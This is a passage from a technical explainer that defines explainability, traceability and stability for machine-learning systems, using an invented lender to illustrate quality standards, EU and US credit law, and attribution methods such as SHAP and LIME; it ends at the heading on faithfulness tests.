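# Explainability, Traceability and Stability of Machine-Learning Systems: Definitions, Measurement and Trade-offs

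## What the three criteria mean

Machine-learning systems are software whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Such a system is explainable when people can understand why it made a decision, traceable when they can follow each decision back to the data, model and settings behind it, and stable when its behaviour does not change without reason. Customers, regulators and engineers ask for all three qualities in lending, hiring, medicine and industry, where a wrong output can do damage and someone is responsible for it.

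The short definitions leave out much disagreement. Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier quality schemes in *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems* and found a consensus on which qualities to measure but no settled names for them, so two contracts can both require "stability" and call for unrelated tests.

### Learned models, and a lender that uses them

A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function's outputs fit past examples. The function's inputs are features, which are measurable properties of the thing in question, such as an applicant's annual income. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254, a March 2025 draft specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC)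 notes that a model's features may not match what the user entered, because several layers of processing can come in between.

Training usually involves chance. For instance, the program may fit each part of the model to a random sample of the examples. Computers generate random draws from a starting number called the random seed. With the same seed, data, code and hardware, an engineer can usually reproduce the model, while a different seed gives a slightly different one.

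The worked examples all concern one lender, which is an invention, as are all its figures. It scores 10,000 loan applications a month with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts an applicant by yes-or-no questions (is annual income above €30,000?) until it reaches an end point that holds a number. Boosting adds such trees one at a time, and the training program fits each new tree to the errors that the sum of the earlier trees still makes. After M trees the score for an applicant with features x is

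F(x) = F₀ + η · [h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x)]

where F₀ is a starting value, h_m(x) is the number that tree m gives, and η is a small factor that damps each correction. The lender converts the score into a risk of default and declines applications above a cut-off.

Two of the features, annual income and debt-to-income ratio, are strongly correlated, as expected when income is the ratio's denominator. A tree can often split on either with much the same effect. One training run may rely mainly on income and another, with a different seed, on the ratio, yet the two models may be almost equally accurate. This is called model multiplicity, where many models have nearly equal accuracy but differ on individual cases or in the features they use. For the lender, a choice that hardly affects accuracy can therefore decide who falls just past the cut-off and which feature appears in an explanation.

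The lender also runs an assistant built on a language model, which is a model trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The assistant is an agent, meaning that software around the language model turns its output into actions, such as opening a file, feeds the results back in and repeats until the task is done. The assistant reads payslips and bank statements, copies figures into the application and drafts the letter to the applicant. The software typically picks each next word at random from likely candidates, so two runs on the same file can produce different letters and different figures. The tree model uses those figures as features.

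Siebert and colleagues distinguish between the model type (such as decision trees), the trained model produced by fitting that type to one dataset, and the ordinary software that does the training and predicting. This distinction is useful in requirements because "decision trees are easy to read" is a claim about a model type, and a trained model with 800 trees may not be easy to read.

### Explainability: rationale and justification

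ISO/IEC defines an AI system as explainable if "a given human audience" can understand, with the system's help, the reasons for its behavior. Because the definition depends on the audience, a system can be explainable to its developers but opaque to the people it is used to judge. The word "reasons" also covers two different things.

A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system based its decision. It identifies causes that affected the decision process. A justification is information that would be enough to choose that decision, with no assumption about what affected the process. In the draft, an explanation is either of these expressed in a way humans can understand.

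A model declines an applicant who has an annual income of €28,000 and debt payments at 48% of income. The lender's written credit policy rejects any debt-to-income ratio above 45%, so the refusal letter cites the ratio, which is a correct justification. But if the trees in this version of the model split mostly on income and the ratio barely moved the score, the letter does not give the rationale. The applicant could pay off debts until the ratio falls to 35%, apply again and still be refused.

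Under the ISO/IEC definition, a system that only issued justifications would count as explainable. The definition is arguably too broad for the purposes listed in the same draft, which include finding the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that a decision "was taken for the right reasons". Both require a rationale, which a buyer has to ask for separately. The usual term for this requirement is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drove the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful, and the letter about the debt ratio is highly plausible.

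The draft also uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well the outcomes predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This check is useful but weak where features are correlated. Even if the lender's model used only income, an explanation based on the debt ratio would predict most of its decisions correctly, because people with low incomes tend to have high ratios.

Several related terms are easily confused with the three criteria. For ISO/IEC, transparency means that stakeholders receive appropriate information about a system's data sources, design choices and limitations. A lender could publish all of this without explaining any individual decision. The draft also splits "black box" into two terms. A closed box is a system that lets people obtain only its outputs. An opaque box does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form, even for someone with full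 access to it. The lender's engineers can inspect all 800 trees, so for them the model is open but still opaque. The opposite of an opaque box is an interpretable model, whose structure is simple enough for a person to read the decision rule directly. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, while a global one describes how the model determines its predictions in general. "Income matters most overall" is a global explanation and may be false for a particular applicant.

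### Traceability: of the work and of the decision

Software engineers have long used "traceability" for links between the products of development. A need leads to a requirement, the requirement to a design, the design to code, and the code to a test, and an engineer can follow the chain in either direction. If the lender requires every refusal letter to state a main reason, an engineer can follow the links to find which component implements that requirement and which test checks it.

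An applicant or auditor usually wants the history of one decision. The trace of a decision is the set of records linking it to its input, model version, code, settings and training data. Lineage is the part of the trace that records where data and models came from and how people or programs transformed them. With a good enough trace, the lender can do a replay, which means running the past decision again to see whether the output is the same.

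Either can exist without the other. The lender may have a complete chain from requirements to tests but not know which model version scored an application in March. Or it may log every version and input but have no record of why it considered the cut-off appropriate.

Standards can blur the two senses of traceability. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the European text of a draft international standard, defines traceability as the degree to which people can trace the outcomes of an AI service to or from user needs. This is close to the engineers' older sense. But the catalogue summary published with the draft refers to "traceability of decisions and actions", and a buyer who read only the summary would expect decision records. The draft also includes accountability, which it carries over from general software quality and lists under security. Accountability is closer to decision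 records because it concerns attributing an action to whoever or whatever performed it.

A trace is also no substitute for an explanation. Replaying the refusal from the stored model and inputs reproduces the score exactly but does not tell the applicant why the application was refused. An explanation produced months later still depends on the trace, because without the right model version and the features as the model received them, including any figure that the assistant misread from a payslip, it may describe a different decision.

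### Stability: four questions

Stability is the degree to which a system's behaviour stays the same under a specified change. It can be tested only if the change is specified. Four changes matter for a learned system, and a system can be stable under one but not another.

The lender's trees nearly always give the same output when the same input is repeated, since adding up fixed trees involves no chance. The assistant's output often varies, so two letters about the same refusal may differ in harmless wording or may name different reasons.

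A slight change in the input can leave a model's output unchanged or make it jump. A boosted-tree score, for example, is flat between split points and jumps at them. An extra €10 of annual income usually changes nothing, but at a split point such as €30,000 it may carry an applicant past the cut-off. According to Siebert and colleagues, one of the basic differences between learned components and ordinary software is that a learned component's output usually depends non-linearly on its input, so small changes in input can lead to large discrepancies in output.

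Stability is the extent to which a system's behaviour stays the same after retraining or an update. Suppose the old and new versions of a lender's model are each right on 9,500 of a month's 10,000 applications, but wrong on a different 500. Accuracy stays at 95%, but 1,000 applicants get a different decision from the new version than they would have got from the old one. Churn, the share of cases on which two versions give different outputs, is therefore 10%, which a report on accuracy alone would not show.

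Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes. If interest rates rise steeply, a debt ratio that used to be safe may become dangerous, and a model that keeps giving the same scores becomes increasingly wrong. In this case, the quality of the decisions should stay constant, though the decisions themselves may have to change. The CEN draft includes a characteristic that works against keeping outputs the same, called functional adaptability, which is the degree to which a system can acquire information from data and use it in future predictions. The draft warns that more adaptability is not necessarily better.

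Learning theory has a separate notion called algorithmic stability, and the shared word misleads people. A training procedure is stable in this sense if replacing or removing one training example and retraining hardly changes the model's loss (the penalty for its errors). Theorists care about this property because it implies that performance on the training data will be close to performance on new data. It resembles the retraining question but is much narrower, because the lender replaces months of data at a time rather than one example. A small change in loss can also still flip a decision. If retraining moves an applicant's estimated risk from 19.9% to 20.1%, the loss barely changes, but the applicant crosses a 20% cut-off.

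Robustness is also closely related to stability, but it concerns whether a system maintains its level of correctness rather than whether its outputs stay the same. The CEN draft defines it as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances". No learned model will meet that standard, so a usable requirement has to list the circumstances. The two versions with 95% accuracy and 10% churn kept their level of correctness but changed a tenth of their decisions. A model that declined everybody would be stable under every input change but useless.

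### Where quality models put the three

A quality model is a list of characteristics that a buyer or tester can use to check a set of requirements for gaps. If the model omits a criterion or lists it under another name, the check will not show that the requirements lack it. The standard quality model for software is ISO/IEC 25010. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), the European adoption of ISO/IEC 25059:2023, extends it to AI, and the CEN draft is the second edition of ISO/IEC 25059. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has a separate guideline on machine-learning quality management, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023).

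| Quality model | Explainability | Traceability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059, first edition | No heading; nearest is transparency | No heading | No heading; nearest is robustness |
| CEN, draft second edition | Only in a note on societal and ethical risk | Service outcomes to or from user needs | Not listed; nearest is robustness |
| Siebert and colleagues | "Interpretability" of the trained model | Absent | Repeatable results after training on different subsets of the data |
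| AIST, fourth edition | A means to quality, not a quality goal | For datasets; operating records come separately | Expected response to inputs outside the dataset |

No characteristic in the ISO/IEC model covers the first stability question, whether a system produces the same outputs for the same inputs. This gap is odd, because the page for ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* begins its case for a separate AI standard with the fact that AI systems do not always do so. The page also lists explainability as something the standard accounts for. The second edition may still change. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary by a software-architecture project, already refers to a final draft.

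Siebert and colleagues built their model around a real system, a classifier that sorts purchase requests into three categories at Fujitsu's accounting centre. They attach a measure to each property, which makes the trade-offs visible. One illustration compares two models for filling in missing values. The first has an average relative error of 5% and no variation between runs. The second has an error of 3%, but its results vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it fails the stability target. Another illustration compares two decision trees. The tree with 20 nodes scores 95% on a standard accuracy measure (the F-score) and the tree with 300 nodes scores 97%, but only the smaller tree meets the interpretability target of at most 20 nodes and a depth of at most five.

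The measures are easy to compute but only loosely related to the properties. A node count doesn't measure whether a loan officer understands the tree. The stability definition concerns training on different subsets, while the target concerns variation across "different runs", which could equally mean repeated training on the same data. The list also has no property for traces, although people at Fujitsu complained that finding the root cause of a wrong classification was not trivial.

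AIST lists stability of the trained model as one of 14 internal qualities, meaning properties of the learned component that developers can measure or build in. It defines a model as stable if it responds as expected to data outside the dataset, and calls the same behaviour on data in the dataset correctness. The stated aims are to rule out poor generalisation and unpredictable behaviour under hostile inputs, which most other authors would treat as generalisation and robustness. AIST covers retraining and changes in the environment separately, under the maintenance of quality in operation, which requires that the system keep up with those changes and that updates not degrade quality by accident. Certifying "stability" to the AIST definition therefore does not commit a supplier to limiting churn.

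AIST argues against making explainability a goal. It treats explaining why a system is good enough to use as the purpose of quality management as a whole. It considers an explanation of how the model behaves to be one means among others, since even ordinary software with fully explicable logic can be unreliable in a complicated environment. This argument is sound for the safety of a machine. It is less convincing for the lender, because a refused applicant wants a reason for the decision rather than an assurance of average quality, and may have a legal right to that reason.

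The guideline is more favourable to keeping the records behind decisions. It requires providers to monitor operation continuously and keep records, both as evidence for stakeholders and for analysis when something goes wrong. However, it uses the term "traceability" for an attribute of datasets. AIST observes that this attribute can hardly be confirmed from the data alone and so depends on control of the process.

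The fourth edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from December 2023, has 14 internal qualities, while the third has nine. The newest English text is the third edition, from January 2023. The fourth is available in Japanese, and AIST's page for the guideline lists its English version as still to come. AIST's course notice of May 2026, *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内*, mentions no later edition.

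Evidence on whether practitioners recognise such lists is limited. Siebert and colleagues report three case studies by Fujitsu Laboratories, each with six people. In the first, three machine-learning developers, two software developers and a project manager reviewed 22 quality properties, 77% of which were already known and in use. In the second, people in the same mix of roles assessed 34 measures. They used 45% of them, wanted to use 28%, and considered 15% too difficult or costly and 10% unnecessary. In the third, three machine-learning developers and three software developers assessed six measures and found 83% of them effective. The groups were small, came from the company whose system shaped the model, and included only people who build systems, not people who receive the decisions. The percentages also pool all the properties, so they don't show whether stability or interpretability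 was among those in use.

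## Setting requirements from users' needs, law and standards

A buyer can use a quality model to check that a contract mentions explainability, but a tester cannot test a clause such as "the system shall be explainable" because no result would count as a failure. A testable requirement has five parts: the person who needs the quality, the decision that person has to make, a measure, a threshold for the measure, and the evidence that will show whether the system meets it. Users' needs determine the first two parts, while law and standards constrain the rest but rarely supply a number.

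### From a vague criterion to a test

A refused applicant has to decide whether to contest the refusal or change something and reapply. A useful letter therefore names a change that would have led to approval. The lender can test the letter by making that change in the applicant's data and running the model again. The letter that gave a debt ratio of 48% as the reason fails this test, because the model would still refuse at 35%. A letter that named an income of €30,500, instead of the applicant's €28,000, might pass. The tester has to update every feature that the change affects. Raising the income to €30,500, for example, also lowers the debt ratio to 44%, because the yearly payments stay at €13,440.

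The table gives one requirement for each of four people who depend on the lender's system. All the figures are invented.

| Who | Decision | Measure | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Contest the refusal, or change something and reapply | Share of letters naming a change that reverses the model's decision | At least 98% | Reruns on 313 random letters, with at most two failures |
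| Loan officer | Uphold or overturn a contested refusal | Share of planted data errors that officers catch | 15 percentage points more with the explanation than without | Trial on past files, with officers assigned at random |
| Model validator | Approve a new model version or send it back | Churn against the current version | At most 3% | Both versions run on the same month of applications |
| Regulator | Find a past refusal lawful or unlawful | Share of decisions that the lender can replay to the same score | 100% of the sample | Files that the regulator picks, replayed from stored records |

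The first two rows concern explainability, the third stability and the fourth traceability. A system can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the others. For example, 3% churn may satisfy a validator, but it doesn't measure whether officers can spot a misread payslip.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already applies to the lender. When a decision with significant effects is based solely on automated processing, the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", contest the decision and ask for human intervention. The lender therefore needs loan officers who can review a refusal.

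In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit standing. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", which requires a rationale rather than a merely plausible justification.

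An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the firm to disclose much more: its formula, the customer's value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The firm was also to list scores from the six months before and after, so that the customer could verify the rest. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements. It considered neither a complex formula nor a description of every step concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the letter in the table's first row.

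A company cannot refuse just because the information contains trade secrets. It must give the allegedly protected material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. But the ruling does not automatically give applicants everything they need to verify an explanation. An applicant who receives a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be unable to tell, so the lender has to test faithfulness itself.

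The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists credit assessment among these systems. Under the Act, the lender is both a provider, because it develops the system, and a deployer, because it uses it. Four articles in the European Commission's published text matter most here: *Article 12* on logging, *Article 13* on transparency, *Article 15* on accuracy and robustness, and *Article 86* on explaining individual decisions.

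Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. A lender could arguably comply by logging faults, alerts and model changes, yet still be unable to reproduce a past loan refusal. Draft logging standards add some detail, but a lender that wants to reproduce past decisions has to include that in its own requirements.

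Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, so this transparency is meant for the loan officer rather than the applicant. The instructions for use must state the tested level of accuracy and robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output. This is weaker than a duty to build in such capabilities, but a system whose output officers could not interpret at all would still breach the article's general rule.

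Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance on both throughout the life cycle. Providers must declare their accuracy metrics and levels. The article sets no figures and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. The two versions of the lender's model with 95% accuracy and 10% churn would seem to satisfy this wording. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provision. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, turns the provision into yes-or-no checks, including whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A system with poor test results could pass that check, because it only establishes that a test took place.

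These three articles do not apply yet. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. One stated reason was that technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates. The duties could therefore take effect before all the standards are available.

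The high-risk rules apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The lender retrains its system regularly, so it should ask its lawyers before December 2027 whether retraining on new data counts as such a change.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it. For the lender, this right matters most when an officer makes the decision based on the score, because the GDPR right centres on fully automated decisions. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively, which would bring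 the explanation close to the Court's standard.

The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by White & Case, also reads the deferral as limited to Chapter III. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems that way are in the postponed Section 1. The relief for existing systems adds to the uncertainty. A cautious lender would treat the right as already in force, which requires little extra work if its letters meet the GDPR standard anyway.

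### What US law requires when a lender refuses credit

In the United States, the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, and applies whether or not a lender uses AI. Lawmakers expected it to discourage discrimination because creditors would know they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn where their credit standing fell short, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

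The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official interpretation that a creditor must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, says that a creditor may not merely cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying credit score. However, the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

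"Debt-to-income ratio" would therefore be specific enough for a US letter, but it would be hard to defend as a principal reason if the ratio had barely affected the score. The applicant also would not learn from the letter how much lower the ratio had to be. An explanation of the kind the EU Court suggested would include that information.

The duty to give reasons for refusing credit remains despite two recent changes. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, as listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In April 2026 it published amendments to Regulation B, effective from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the notice of reasons.

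### What guidance adds

US banking agencies also publish guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other agencies and expects it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

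The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats interpretability as a means of validation. A validator has to assess whether a model's design is sound. Reviewing the underlying theory works well for some models, but "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. With 800 boosted trees there is little theory to review, so the lender's validator would probably use one of those methods. A bank could rely on benchmarking alone, without any interpretability measure.

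The validator should examine a model more closely when its materiality is higher. Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, or how much depends on its output. A model that decides 10,000 loan applications a month should meet stricter requirements than one that picks recipients for a newsletter. The guidance also asks for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to bring about changes. For the validator's row in the table, this implies that the team that built the new version should not approve it.

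SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, announced a request for information on them. If the lender were a US bank, the guidance would cover its tree model but not its assistant. However, the assistant copies the figures that the tree model uses, and under the guidance the quality of inputs is part of a model's risk, so a validator would still have good grounds to check the copying.

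The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approaches the matter from measurement. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, whatever their quality.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands the explanation.
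- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works. This is faithfulness.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principles help identify what a requirement has left out. The applicant's row in the table tests whether one claim in the letter is accurate, but the applicant may not understand an accurate letter, so the lender needs a second requirement for comprehension. No row covers knowledge limits, but the lender could add one that requires the model to refer an applicant to an officer when the file is unlike anything in the training data. Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on how to evaluate the knowledge limits principle.

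They also point out that an explanation can be accurate without being meaningful to its reader, and vice versa. A short explanation may be easy to understand but leave out most of how the system works, while a full one may be accurate but useless to a layperson. A single threshold for "explanation quality" across applicants and validators would hide this difference.

### Choosing the threshold

The CFPB's remark about four reasons is the closest thing to a numerical limit on explanations in any of these texts. SR 26-2 refers to performance thresholds, but the bank sets these itself. Leaving the numbers open makes sense because an error rate that is tolerable for a newsletter would be far too high for a loan, but it means that each team has to justify its own number.

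One way to set a limit is to start from a baseline. Suppose the lender retrains its current model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and finds an average churn of 2% between the resulting models. A limit of 1% would then reject most new versions for differences due to chance. The 3% limit in the table allows slightly more than this chance variation. But a baseline only shows what is normal, so it is a poor target if the old process sent out wrong letters for years.

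The cost of error gives a firmer footing. Let p be an applicant's risk of default, G the lender's gain if the loan is repaid and L its loss on a default. Lending pays on average when (1 − p) · G is greater than p · L, so the lender should decline when

p > G / (G + L)

With an invented gain of €1,000 and loss of €4,000, the cut-off is 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%.

The same reasoning works for explanations, but the answer depends on whose costs count. Suppose the lender sends 3,000 refusal letters a month, and each letter with a wrong reason costs it €60 in complaints and rework. A check that costs €4,000 a month and cuts wrong letters from 5% to 2% prevents 90 of them and saves €5,400. A second check at the same price, which cuts them from 2% to 1%, saves only €1,800, so the lender would stop at 2%. But if each wrong letter also costs the applicant €200 in wasted effort and delay, the second check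 prevents €7,800 in combined costs and is worth adding. An applicant who receives a wrong letter is entitled to a correct one even if the lender meets its 2% target.

Human performance is a third reference point. Phillips and colleagues note that some people would hold machines to a much higher standard than humans, while others would settle for parity, and they recommend measuring the human baseline in either case. This is straightforward for copying figures from payslips, because the lender can have two clerks copy the same documents and count their mistakes. If officers agree with each other on the main reason for a refusal in only 80% of files, requiring the assistant to agree with an officer in 95% is probably unrealistic.

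Human explanations are a poor standard for judging the faithfulness of a model's explanations. Phillips and colleagues conclude from the psychological literature that people's explanations of their own judgments are "largely unreliable". A loan officer cannot rerun last month's decision with a different income to see what would have happened. The lender can do this with its tree-based model, so it can reasonably require more faithful explanations from the model than from an officer.

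The threshold also determines how much evidence the lender needs. If 2% of letters are wrong, a random sample of 149 contains no wrong letter about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of 149 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 2%. But a lender with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test only about 22% of the time. Checking 313 letters and allowing up to two wrong ones gives the same protection against a 2% error rate and raises the chance of passing at a 1% error rate to about 39%. A lender that wants to pass reliably has to check still more letters or get its error rate well below 1%.

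## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

To count wrong letters, the lender must be able to check each one. If a letter names a change that would reverse the refusal, the lender can check it by rerunning the model once with that change. Most explanation software instead produces feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input feature contributed to an output. No single rerun can confirm that the debt ratio "contributed 7 points", because the meaning of "contributed" depends on the method.

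### How the main explanations are made

SHAP values are attributions that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from game theory. The method starts from the prediction with no feature known, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the prediction. That change depends on which features are already known, so the method averages it over all possible orders:

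φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A simplified version of the lender's model, with invented figures, uses only the debt ratio and income. Its average predicted risk of default is 8%. For one applicant, the predicted risk is 14% when only the debt ratio is known, 12% when only income is known and 20% when both are known.

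| Order | Debt ratio adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 14 − 8 = 6 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Income first | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

The attributions of 7 and 5 points sum to 12, the gap between this applicant's 20% and the average of 8%. SHAP values always have this property, called completeness. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have it and also meet two other reasonable conditions. One is that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes v as given, though, and most of the problems come from v. Computing time is a smaller problem. Twenty features already have over a million subsets, so programs sample them or exploit the structure of the trees.

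LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model near one case with a simple linear formula. The program makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

where f(z) is the original model's output for copy z and the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the case. A cap on the number of features keeps g short, and its coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of unseen posts, but LIME showed it relying on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

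A linear formula can also fit badly. The lender's score is flat between split points, so copies very close to the applicant all get the same score and every coefficient is zero. If the copies are spread more widely, the formula combines several jumps into one slope. The explanation therefore depends on the spread the user chooses and on which copies are randomly drawn. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and showing the result with the explanation.

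Gradient methods are for neural networks, whose output usually has a slope. The gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the output changes with feature j at the case itself. It can be near zero where the output has levelled off, even if feature j is what raised the output to that level. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the slopes along a straight path from a reference input b, such as a black image, to the case x:

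IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

These attributions sum to f(x) − f(b), so they are complete too. The lender cannot use gradients on its trees, because the slope is zero between split points and undefined at them.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. The program searches for the altered application x′ that is closest to x and that the model would approve. The letter citing an income of €30,500 is an example. Many changes may reverse the same refusal, so someone has to choose among them. A true counterfactual also need not give the main reason for the refusal. An applicant whose predicted risk is just above the cut-off might be approved after closing a credit card, even though low income accounts for most of that risk.

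Attributions and counterfactuals can point to different features even when both are calculated correctly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The procedure ranks factors by their Shapley values, computed against an approved reference applicant. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with two reasons names missed payments and credit checks. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting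 either factor in the letter. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

### What "unknown" means when features are correlated

The model needs a debt ratio to run, so computing a prediction with "income alone known" requires filling one in. One way is to average the model's predictions over the debt ratios of people with the same income. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call this the observational definition. Their interventional definition averages over the ratios of all applicants, whatever their income. Lundberg and Lee use the observational definition for SHAP values, but some of their shortcuts assume independent features, which gives the interventional version. The two definitions agree when features are independent, but they can differ for the lender because its features are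 not independent.

Suppose the model uses only income and ignores the debt ratio. The average risk is again 8% and the applicant's is 20%. Under the interventional definition, learning the ratio leaves the prediction at 8%, so the ratio gets 0 points and income gets all 12. The observational definition instead uses the average prediction for people with this applicant's ratio. They tend to have low incomes, so that average is, say, 16%. The ratio then gets ½ · [(16 − 8) + (20 − 20)] = 4 points and income gets 8, so a third of the credit goes to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real health data, where body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not use it.

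*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the right definition of Shapley values depends on the purpose, since interventional values describe the model and observational ones describe the patterns in the data. The paper's test used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and set each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with the highest attribution. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear and the test changed features in the same way as the interventional definition. The choice of definition still matters for applicants, because observational values can give weight to a feature that the model ignores, and changing that feature cannot help them.

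A refusal letter should therefore use the interventional definition. The official interpretation of the US Regulation B, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, supports this by requiring a credit-scoring lender's reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". The drawback of the interventional definition is that it runs the model on implausible applicants, such as one with an income of €90,000 and a debt ratio of 48%, which implies yearly payments of €43,200. The observational definition avoids such cases but needs the distribution of each feature given the others. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown and has to be estimated.

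The choice of reference group also matters. The 12-point figure is relative to the average applicant, but a refused applicant wants to know why they fell short of approval. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval boundary. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, although their example uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature.

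*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The lender should at least record which definition of "unknown" and which reference group it used, and whether the points refer to the risk or the underlying score.

### Tests of faithfulness

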